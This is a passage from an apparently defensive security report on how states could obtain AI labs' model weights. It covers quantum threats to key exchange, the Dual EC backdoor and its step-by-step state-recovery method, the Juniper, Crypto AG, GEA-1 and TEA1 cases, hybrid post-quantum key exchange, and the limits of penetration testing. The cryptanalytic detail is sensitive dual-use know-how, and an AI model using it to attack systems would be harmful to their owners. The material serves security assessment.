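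Attacks on implementations, meaning the software or chips that carry out the encryption, keep improving in open research too. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) reviewed studies in which AI models helped to extract keys from protected devices by analysing leaked signals such as power use, which doesn't require breaking the cipher.

All this suggests that in the early 2010s the agencies couldn't easily read everything, but it doesn't rule out that they could break some encryption. An agency with a secret break would still steal keys whenever that was easier, and would save the break for targets it couldn't reach otherwise, since each use risks revealing it. Even a large leak could omit the most secret methods, because analysts who receive decrypted messages often don't know how their colleagues obtained them. The most informative leaks are also now more than a decade old.

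A lack of public reports that a cipher has been broken is informative only if a break would probably have become public. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency can break a cipher, and a 95 percent chance that such a break would stay secret. The lack of reports lowers the first estimate only to about 9.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but any others in which breaks usually stay secret would give a similar result.

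Years of failed public attacks are better evidence, because they show that a break is hard to find, but they can still mislead. SIKE, a method designed to resist quantum computers, survived about a decade of study and several rounds of NIST's competition. In 2022, two Belgian researchers broke one version in about an hour on an ordinary processor, using mathematics published in the 1990s. Older methods such as AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, have had far more scrutiny, so a similar surprise is less likely for them, though no private test can rule it out.

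### The quantum threat

Scientists already know how to break most of today's key exchanges with a large quantum computer. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method that would let such a machine factor big numbers and recover the secret powers in Diffie–Hellman. It would also break elliptic curves and RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of factoring. Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that even 128-bit AES stays secure against quantum computers, though with a smaller margin. The main danger to a lab is therefore that an attacker breaks the key exchange at the start of a transfer and obtains the AES key that protects the weights.

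Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors. A machine has to combine many physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Better algorithms and error correction have sharply lowered the number needed:

- **RSA with 2048-bit keys.** Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimated that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could break a key in less than a week. In 2019, he and a colleague had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. Both estimates assume the same hardware, in which one operation in a thousand fails, so the saving came entirely from better methods.
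- **Elliptic curves with 256-bit keys.** Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes. Their calculation is for the curve that Bitcoin uses, but they expect similar curves to be about as easy to break.

Some estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption are below 100,000. Babbush and colleagues note that these assume much more complicated connections between qubits, which nobody has yet demonstrated in this type of machine. One such design would need almost a month to break an RSA key.

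No machine close to this size is publicly known. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest current devices at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, around 400 times too few even for the elliptic-curve estimate. Experiments have produced at most about a hundred logical qubits, and the attack needs at least 1,200. Older estimates of the qubits required were far higher, including one from 2022 of 317 million physical qubits to break a curve in an hour. A state could be ahead of the public record, but a lead of this size would be hard to hide, because it would take years of specialised manufacturing and a large share of the world's few experts.

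Some of the mathematics is becoming secret again, though. Babbush's team, most of whom work at Google, withheld the design of their attack so that nobody could misuse it. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a design of the stated size exists without seeing it. They also argued that it is now prudent for researchers in general to stop publishing such details.

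The head start was short. Within about three months, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) presented designs that needed almost the same number of logical qubits and about 11 percent fewer of the most demanding operations. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a claim by the company Initio Intelligence that it had cut those operations to between 25 and 28 million, from the 70 to 90 million in Google's estimate. Open researchers took much longer to catch up on differential cryptanalysis, at a time when few people outside governments studied ciphers. But if more teams follow Google's example, an assessor should treat published estimates as an upper limit on what an attacker would need.

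### Official deadlines and progress so far

Replacement methods exist, and NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key exchange. In a draft that November, it proposed discouraging RSA with 2048-bit keys after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in 2025 to finish planning their migration by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and move the rest by 2035.

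Companies have adopted post-quantum key exchange faster than those deadlines require. Google said in 2022 that it had added post-quantum protection to its internal traffic, the kind of traffic that MUSCULAR had copied a decade earlier. Chrome turned on post-quantum key exchange by default in 2024, and Amazon's cloud offers it for several services, including key management. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human-generated traffic it saw used post-quantum key exchange.

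These systems generally use a hybrid exchange, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both. This protects the lab if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw like the one in SIKE.

AI labs publish much less about their own connections. A customer's connection to a chatbot may have post-quantum protection while the one that carries the model's weights to another data centre does not. An assessor can check this without breaking any encryption, because two machines normally send their choice of key exchange unencrypted when they start a TLS connection. The check should cover VPNs and remote logins as well as the website.

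Certificates and signatures also need replacing, but less urgently than key exchanges. An attacker who records a key exchange today could use a future quantum computer to decrypt the conversation, but couldn't use one to impersonate a lab's server in a conversation that has already ended.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A state that taps cables can store encrypted traffic until it has a machine that can read it. This strategy is called harvest now, decrypt later. A lab's traffic is exposed to it if:

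years of secrecy needed + years until the lab migrates > years until the machine exists

The first two terms are added because the lab keeps sending vulnerable traffic until it finishes migrating, and the last file it sends must then stay secret for its full useful life. The table assumes a 2-year migration and compares two guesses about when the machine arrives. All figures are illustrative.

| What the traffic contains | Secrecy needed | Total with migration | Machine in 6 years | Machine in 15 years |
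|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 year | 3 years | Safe | Safe |
| A research secret | 10 years | 12 years | Exposed | Safe |
| Customers' medical conversations | 20 years | 22 years | Exposed | Exposed |

The migration date is the only term the lab controls. If the lab waited until 2035, about nine years from now, the total for weights would rise to 10 years, and a machine that arrived in six years would expose the weights too.

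Most weights may need to stay secret for less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate a year earlier was about a year. By either estimate, a state that waited six years to decrypt a model would probably get something worse than the open models available by then.

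The lag is an average across benchmark scores, and it could grow if open developers fell behind or labs kept their best models private. Old weights can also be useful because they may contain private data that the model memorised in training, or may help an attacker find weaknesses in later models built from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that old weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make the model.

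The techniques themselves are harder to value. Some give a lab an advantage for only weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while others stay valuable for years because nobody else discovers them. A stolen technique can also improve every later model the thief trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Ten years is therefore a cautious assumption for how long a research secret stays valuable, since few will last that long in such a fast-moving field. But the lab can't know in advance which ones will, and staff discuss all of them over the same encrypted connections.

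The first machine would also have limited capacity. At 18 to 23 minutes per key, it could break between 23,000 and 29,000 elliptic-curve key exchanges a year if it ran continuously. A busy lab makes far more connections than that, so the state would have to choose which ones to decrypt. Weights would be easy to pick out, since encryption doesn't hide the size of a 2-terabyte transfer, and one key might decrypt the whole file. Some older systems are more vulnerable because they use the same RSA key to protect every connection to a server, so a week's work on that key could expose years of recorded traffic.

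Migration does not protect traffic that a state has already stored. The lab can make some of that traffic useless to the state by changing every password and long-lived key that was sent over a vulnerable connection, but it cannot do the same for research secrets.

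## How can a standard or a product be weakened on purpose?

An agency that can't break an encryption method may be able to get its targets to adopt one it can break. It can propose a flawed algorithm to a standards body, secretly own the company that sells the equipment, or tamper with the equipment on its way to the customer. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA supplied. American and international bodies made it a standard in 2005 and 2006.

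### How the Dual EC backdoor works

A generator like Dual EC keeps a secret number called its state. Each time it runs, it uses the state to compute an output and a new state, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output. Computers use some outputs as secret keys and send others openly, because each TLS connection begins with random numbers that anyone on the line can read. A sound generator must therefore make it infeasible to work back from an output to the state.

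Dual EC does its arithmetic with the points of an elliptic curve, each of which has an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. Two points on the curve can be added to give a third, and sP means the point P added to itself s times. Computing sP is quick even if s is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP without a large quantum computer. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From a state s, the generator computes:

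next state = x-coordinate of sP

output = x-coordinate of sQ, with its top 16 bits removed

In the smallest version, coordinates are 256 bits long, so each step produces 30 bytes of output.

For any two such points on this curve, some number d satisfies P = dQ. Finding d from the two points is infeasible, but a designer who picks d first and then computes one point from the other knows it from the start. As Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained in 2007, that person can recover the state from one block of output:

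1. The attacker sees 30 bytes of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each one, the curve's equation gives the y-coordinate. About half match no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates for sQ.
3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by d. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state.
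4. The attacker computes the next output from each candidate state and keeps the one that matches what the generator really produced.

The same trick works with powers of small numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. If Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is the remainder of 5³, or 125, which is 10. When the state is 4, the output is the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁴, which is 18.

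An attacker who sees only the output, 4, raises it to the power 3 and gets 64, which also leaves 18. The attacker now has the state and can predict the next output by raising 5 to the power 18, which leaves 6. Raising 6 to the power 3 gives the state after that, 9, and so on for as long as the generator runs. Someone who didn't know d could find it here by trying a few powers, but not with numbers as large as those used in practice.

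### How Dual EC became a standard

Few people outside the standards committees could have known that the NSA had supplied Dual EC. The two authors named on NIST's standard both worked for NIST. Don Johnson of the company Entrust presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop in July 2004, arguing that its "increased assurance" justified its slowness. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed the NSA's part from drafts and emails that came out a decade later. In one draft, the NIST author John Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to check his section on Dual EC, adding that he was "really blowing smoke here".

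In October 2004, Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the backdoor. Johnson added that generating Q another way would have made the private key very hard for anyone to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

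The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had its own draft on random number generators, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The American delegation objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same two points. In 2005, ISO published a standard containing Dual EC.

Several people warned the committees before NIST published its own version. Two employees of Certicom had found the backdoor by January 2005 but apparently didn't report it to ANSI, the American standards body working in parallel with NIST. According to Kelsey, Ferguson did tell ANSI later that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. In March 2006, the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen objected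 that the outputs were measurably biased, and two Dutch researchers strengthened his attack in May. NIST published the standard in June without removing the bias.

NIST did add an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it recommended against doing so and refused to certify any product that used them. Companies that sell encryption to the American government need that certification, so in practice they had to use the NSA's points.

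Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public in August 2007 but stressed that they weren't accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. NIST told a critic it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers", and kept the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use Dual EC after that.

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on leaked documents about an NSA programme to make commercial encryption exploitable, which had a budget of about $250 million a year. The Times wrote that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual EC. NIST's records showed that dozens of commercial products offered Dual EC, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used encryption library from RSA Security.

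Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed. It also said it had never taken on a project intending to weaken its products, but it didn't deny that the NSA had paid it. Two months later, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. NIST had advised against using Dual EC in September 2013, and it removed the algorithm from its standard in April 2014.

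### What an attack on real software costs

The 2007 attack needs a run of consecutive output, and it wasn't obvious that a real connection would reveal enough. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on four TLS libraries in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They didn't know the NSA's d, so they replaced the standard points in each library with a pair whose d they had chosen. Acting as an eavesdropper, they then measured the worst-case time for a cluster of 16 processors to recover a server's state.

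| Library | Worst-case time | Why |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds | The server openly sends more than 30 consecutive bytes, so only 16 bits are missing |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes | The server sends only 28 useful bytes, so 32 bits are missing |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 minutes, or 3 hours if the attacker has only one connection | The server sends values in a less convenient order |
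| OpenSSL, after a repair | 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer | The library mixes in the time, a counter and a process number, which the attacker may have to guess |

With about 1,000 processors, an attacker would finish most of these attacks within a minute. After recovering the state, the attacker can compute the connection's secret key and read everything sent over it. With some types of certificate, the attacker can also recover the server's long-term signing key and impersonate the server later. If an AI lab had sent its weights between two data centres with BSAFE for C, anyone who knew d and had tapped the line could have read them.

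Small programming decisions had a large effect on whether the attack worked, though. The certified version of OpenSSL failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so probably nobody used Dual EC there. Under the 2006 standard, mixing extra input into the state could stop the attack. In March 2007, NIST added a step to the algorithm that made the attack possible again when the attacker could guess the extra input. The official reason was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have given that protection without making the backdoor easier to use.

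The Defense Department also requested and paid for a proposed addition to TLS, co-written by an NSA employee, that would have made computers send more random data unencrypted. The extra data would reduce the computation needed to attack Dual EC. RSA built the feature into BSAFE but left it switched off in the version that Checkoway and colleagues examined. The project page *Extended Random* (2014) reports finding no security benefit in the feature and suggests that the NSA either mistakenly believed it helped or wanted to make attacks easier.

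### How someone took over Juniper's version

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which many companies used to run VPNs between their offices. In December 2015, it announced that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two separate changes. One let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. The other replaced the Q in Juniper's copy of Dual EC, which let whoever chose the new value decrypt VPN traffic just by listening to it.

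Juniper had seemed safe from this. It had said in 2013 that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points instead of the NSA's and passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, so an attacker would never see the raw output. But the researcher Willem Pinckaers noticed an error in the code that was supposed to connect the two generators, as CIO reported. Both routines used the same counter. The Dual EC routine left the counter at its final value, so the loop that should have run the second generator ended without running it.

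The error dated from the 2008 release that introduced Dual EC. In that release, a random number that the devices send openly when they set up a VPN also grew from 20 bytes to 32, just enough to reveal a full block of output. Checkoway and colleagues installed their own Q and showed that they could decrypt a VPN connection using only a recording of it.

The attackers changed Q in 2012, so they may have been able to read customers' traffic for three years. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon insisted on it, and that investigators had linked the change to Q to hackers working for the Chinese government. Juniper hasn't publicly named a culprit. If Bloomberg is right, a rival state replaced only a few dozen bytes to take over a backdoor that the NSA had designed for itself.

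Much of the Dual EC story is well established, but the claims about intentions and use are less certain:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anyone who knows d can predict the generator | The mathematics proves it, and researchers have demonstrated it with their own points |
| The NSA supplied P and Q | Kelsey has confirmed it, and NIST's emails agree |
| The NSA kept d | Inference: nobody outside the agency is known to have seen it |
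| The NSA meant to weaken the standard | Strong inference from the leaked memos and from its ban on discussing safer points |
| The NSA paid RSA to make Dual EC the default | Reuters reported it; RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator |
| Someone replaced Juniper's Q | Juniper announced the unauthorised code, and researchers found the new value in it |
| The NSA or Juniper's attackers read traffic this way | Inference: no decrypted traffic has come to light |

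Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose such a slow and ugly generator, and was happy for others to pick their own points. That account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule and the reported payment to RSA. George also challenged his critics to show that the attack works in practice. Checkoway and colleagues had done so a month earlier.

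### Secret ownership, export limits and intercepted parcels

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970, citing the agencies' internal histories. The agencies influenced the machines' design to make sure they could read many customers' messages. Germany sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993. Many customers had trusted the company because Switzerland was neutral, and an assessor who relies only on a supplier's nationality could make the same mistake.

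**GEA-1** is a cipher that encrypted early mobile internet connections. The European standards institute ETSI designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key and kept the algorithm secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the algorithm from a source and showed in 2021 that two of its three internal registers, which together hold 64 bits, could start in only 2^40 combinations. An attacker therefore has to search about a trillion possibilities, around 17 million times fewer than a 64-bit key should give.

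The researchers tried to reproduce the weakness with randomly chosen registers and concluded that it was extremely unlikely to be an accident. ETSI, the body responsible for the cipher, more or less confirmed this when it told the news site Motherboard that the designers had followed export rules that limited the cipher's strength. That is unusually good evidence of intent.

**TETRA.** Police forces, armies and infrastructure operators in many countries use TETRA radios, which follow another ETSI standard. In 2023, the Dutch firm Midnight Blue published an analysis of TEA1, the TETRA cipher meant for wide export. Its key has 80 bits, but the first step of the algorithm compresses it to 32. That leaves four billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can search in about a minute. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and again pointed to export controls. For an AI lab, the most likely exposure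 is through the radios of guards at a data centre. A burglar could listen in to learn when they are on patrol.

Only the holder of d could use the flaw in Dual EC, but anyone who learned how GEA-1 and TEA1 worked could break them. By the time researchers published the attacks on GEA-1 and TEA1, states were no longer the only ones who could carry them out.

**Intercepted equipment.** An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted routers and servers on their way to targets. Staff took the parcels to a secret location, opened them, installed surveillance implants, resealed them, and sent them on. A photograph shows a team opening a Cisco box. Cisco protested to President Obama and later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses for worried customers. Buying from an honest manufacturer would not protect a lab from this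 attack, because the equipment can be altered without the manufacturer's knowledge.

### What an outside reviewer could have found

Any competent reader could have found some of these weaknesses in the first draft, while others took decades to find. The difference depended mostly on what outsiders were allowed to see.

| Case | Weakness dates from | Public evidence | What the finder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
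| Dual EC | 2004 draft | 2007 | The published algorithm |
| Juniper | 2008; new Q in 2012 | 2015 | The software, and skill in taking it apart |
| Crypto AG | 1970 at the latest | Press reports in the 1990s; internal histories in 2020 | Help from insiders |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | The secret algorithm |
| TEA1 | 1990s | 2023 | A radio from which to extract the secret algorithm |
| Intercepted routers | 2010 at the latest | 2013 and 2014 | Leaked documents |

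A reviewer of the 2004 draft of Dual EC could have seen that someone might hold d, that nobody had explained where Q came from, and that faster generators without this problem were available. That was enough to reject the algorithm, even though the reviewer could never have proved that the NSA held d. An assessor today should likewise report an unexplained constant without waiting for proof that someone can exploit it.

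The weakness in Juniper's product would have been harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer who accepted the company's 2013 statement would have recorded two good defences, neither of which worked. Outsiders worked out the flaw within days of Juniper's 2015 announcement, once they knew where to look. In the three years before the announcement, nobody had compared successive versions of the software closely enough to notice the new Q.

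Some Crypto AG employees noticed that the designs were weak. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired machines in Syria on his own initiative, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. An American diplomatic cable from 2006, which WikiLeaks published, contained a clue to TEA1's weakness. In it, a seller reassured officials that the encryption in radios meant for Iran was under 40 bits.

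Secrecy hid the weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1 for more than twenty years, and capable academics or consultants broke each cipher soon after obtaining its algorithm. A lab can therefore make it a rule not to buy any product whose maker won't disclose the encryption algorithm. This rule would have excluded both ciphers but not Dual EC, whose algorithm was public. Disclosure lets outsiders find a flaw, but someone still has to act on it, and NIST took almost seven years after the public warning to withdraw Dual EC.

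To detect tampering in transit, reviewers can inspect equipment when it arrives, comparing a router's software with the manufacturer's signed copy and its circuit board with a known good one. A carefully made implant in a chip could pass both checks, so it also helps to buy some devices off the shelf under another name, which makes it harder for an agency to tell which parcels are the lab's.

### Defences against a hidden flaw

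A designer can make it harder to hide a secret in an algorithm's constants by deriving them from values that anyone can check. The hash function SHA-256, for example, takes its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. NIST could have produced a new Q for Dual EC in a similar way, and nobody would then have known d.

The defence is imperfect, because a dishonest designer can try thousands of natural-looking recipes and keep one that happens to give a weak result. Bernstein, Lange and other researchers demonstrated this in 2014 by rigging innocent-looking recipes for elliptic curves. The defence works best against flaws like the one in Dual EC, where the designer has to derive the constant from a secret.

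Mixing several sources of randomness protects against a bad generator. If a computer properly combines the outputs of two independent generators, an attacker has to predict both. The internet standard RFC 8937 describes a related method, in which a server mixes each output with a value derived from its long-term private key. An attacker who can predict the generator then also needs that key. Juniper's second generator was meant as such a safeguard. Its failure shows why an assessor should test that the mixing happens, for example by feeding the first generator a fixed, known state and checking whether the final output is still unpredictable.

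Hybrid key exchange applies the same principle by combining two algorithms. IESG's *Document Action*, the approval notice for a general hybrid design, describes the aim as security "even if a way is found to defeat" all but one of the algorithms. The combination works as long as the algorithms don't share a flaw, which is a separate problem for an assessor who counts layers.

### NIST's reforms

After the 2013 disclosures, NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it makes cryptographic standards. The panel reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too much on the NSA. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST adopted written principles for its process, including openness and a public record of how it handles comments.

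NIST chose ML-KEM through an open competition that drew 69 complete entries. A team made up largely of European academics and industry researchers designed the winning method. Outsiders had years to attack it, whereas NIST had allowed only six and a half weeks for comments on Dual EC. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, however, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sued for records of NIST's contacts with the agency during the competition.

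ML-KEM also has no equivalent of P and Q. For each new key, both sides derive a large table of numbers from a fresh random seed, so no designer could have fixed those numbers in advance. The more realistic worry is that ML-KEM has an unpublished mathematical weakness that an agency might know about, as the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis before it was published.

### Should ML-KEM be used alone?

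The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for TLS, has been arguing since 2025 about whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone. Nearly everyone agrees that it should specify hybrids that combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve.

Bernstein, the leading opponent, accuses the NSA and GCHQ of trying to get standards bodies to endorse weaker encryption. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms* quotes his argument that the NSA can use the American military budget to sway the process, because suppliers need the NSA's approval. It also quotes William Layton of the NSA, who wrote in June 2024 that the agency did "not anticipate supporting hybrid in national security systems". The French and German security agencies, by contrast, recommend hybrids.

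The opponents' technical case doesn't depend on the NSA's motives. If someone broke ML-KEM in 2035, as two researchers broke SIKE, a state could read every recorded connection that had used ML-KEM alone, but not the hybrid ones.

The extra protection also adds little data or computing time. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put the overhead of a hybrid at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. ML-KEM in its middle size already needs messages of 1,184 and 1,088 bytes, so 32 more bytes adds about 3 percent to a message.

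Supporters answer that the specification wouldn't make anyone drop hybrids. In the same mailing-list discussion, Dukhovni (2026) argued that it only gives people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. Salz (2026) complained that critics ignore the risk that organisations adopting hybrids now will have to switch again later. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, the older half of a hybrid will add complexity but little security.

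Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that mobile and Wi-Fi standards groups outside the IETF have also asked for a stable reference. Some programs already support ML-KEM alone, without waiting for the IETF's decision.

In December 2025, the working group's chairs found no consensus for publication. Bernstein counted 22 objectors in the next round, in February 2026. After a third round, the chairs declared "rough consensus" on 19 July, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had arrived at that number, and they declined to publish a detailed analysis. Ivezic, a consultant who thinks the outcome was defensible, faults them for refusing. His criticism is fair, because much of the Dual EC affair depended on decisions that nobody had to explain.

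By October 2026, Connolly's (2026) *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* was awaiting final editing before publication as an informational document. The IETF's registry will mark its three ML-KEM-only options "N", meaning that the IETF has made no statement about their suitability. By contrast, Kwiatkowski's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, which is on the formal standards track, defines three hybrids, and the most widely used one is marked as recommended. The mathematician Tanja Lange, one of the objectors, fears that buyers will take any published specification as an endorsement and never look at the registry.

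Dual EC also came up in the dispute for a technical reason. In ML-KEM, one side picks a random number and sends it, encrypted, to the other. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that this gives the other side the random number generator's raw output, which an attack on a generator like Dual EC needs.

An earlier version of the algorithm scrambled the number with a hash first. NIST dropped that step because its rules already require an approved generator, but Dual EC was once approved too. Connolly's text now warns about the risk, cites the 2014 experiments on Dual EC, and suggests RFC 8937 as extra protection.

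Neither side has shown that ML-KEM is weak, and a lab doesn't need to settle the argument about the NSA's motives. It controls both ends of the links that carry its weights, so it can require a hybrid there with almost no overhead. ML-KEM alone makes more sense where a government customer's rules demand it. An assessor can tell the two apart in the opening messages of a TLS connection, where 513 means ML-KEM-768 alone and 4588 means the most common hybrid.

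## What do private tests and labs' commitments leave out?

Private testers can't lawfully carry out any of the four state-only attacks, and most AI labs don't claim that their defences would stop a state. Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its security, explicitly excludes targeted attacks by states. European and American rules let each lab choose which attackers it defends against.

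### What a client can permit

A penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, is legal because the systems' owner has agreed to it, but the owner can't agree on anyone else's behalf. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses. Sheriff's deputies arrested two of its testers inside the Dallas County courthouse at night, because the county ran the building and nobody had told it about the test. Prosecutors first charged the pair with burglary, then dropped the case in January 2020.

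An AI lab relies heavily on property that belongs to others. The US Wiretap Act makes intercepting other people's communications a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under federal law, one party to a communication can usually consent to its interception, so a lab can let testers record its own messages, but it can't consent for strangers whose traffic runs through the same backbone cable. California, where several of the largest labs are based, generally requires everyone involved to consent.

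The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and only a telecom carrier can authorise access to its routers. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't change the law or stop a carrier from suing.

In Britain, intercepting messages on a public telecom network without lawful authority is an offence under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, punishable by up to two years in prison. Interception is lawful if both the sender and the recipient consent.

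These laws still let testers record a lab's own transfers. When a lab sends weights between two of its data centres, it is both the sender and the recipient, so testers could record that traffic partway along the route if the carrier agreed. Unlike a state, testers couldn't search the rest of the backbone.

Testers also can't imitate a secret legal order well. In the United States, it is a crime to impersonate a federal officer or forge a judge's signature. Some criminals do it anyway, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. A cloud company could agree to a drill with a fake order, but the drill would only show whether its staff can spot a forgery, whereas the company would have to obey a real order or challenge it in court.

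Whatever they are permitted to do, testers can't have a state's position in the network or its secret knowledge, and they also have much less time. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks. RAND describes an ordinary state operation as 100 people working for a year, which is 5,200 person-weeks, or about 170 times as much.

The AI industry mostly recommends familiar security methods. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that many of the important controls for frontier AI are "foundational to all cybersecurity", including penetration testing, red-teaming and continuous monitoring. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His advice makes sense for break-ins, because a state's hackers leave many of the same traces as other intruders. But none of these three methods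 would normally reveal a tap on a carrier's cable or a secret order to a cloud company.

### The attackers Anthropic excludes

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own and doesn't correspond to RAND's security levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers these protections are meant to stop: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic insiders", and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted techniques.

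State programmes that target Anthropic specifically are out of scope. So are about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days.

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It excluded states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for weapons, since a state can employ its own weapons scientists, but it doesn't address a state that steals the weights to save the cost of training a model or to speed up its own AI research.

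The exclusion also covers more employees than its wording suggests. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who handles weights as part of the job and decides to steal them is therefore out of scope, even if no government is involved.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It does have a defence against such insiders, since anyone who wants access to weights needs a second person's approval.

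Anthropic considered six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud services, gaining extra privileges once inside, and getting the data out. The supplier route partly overlaps with the attacks only states can carry out, because it includes tampered software and attacks on cloud companies. The list doesn't mention taps on outside lines, secret orders to providers or broken encryption.

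One of Anthropic's less common controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. It should slow an intruder trying to copy terabytes, but it doesn't protect against a cable tap.

Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also obtained several standard security certifications and hired penetration testers, but the 2025 report doesn't give the results of the penetration tests or state which attackers the testers imitated.

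### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it presented a stronger security standard for more capable models as its own commitment. Protection at RAND's SL4, the first level meant to stop most ordinary state operations, now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone to add protections, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

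Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, consider this a weaker commitment to future security, though Anthropic kept its existing protections. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

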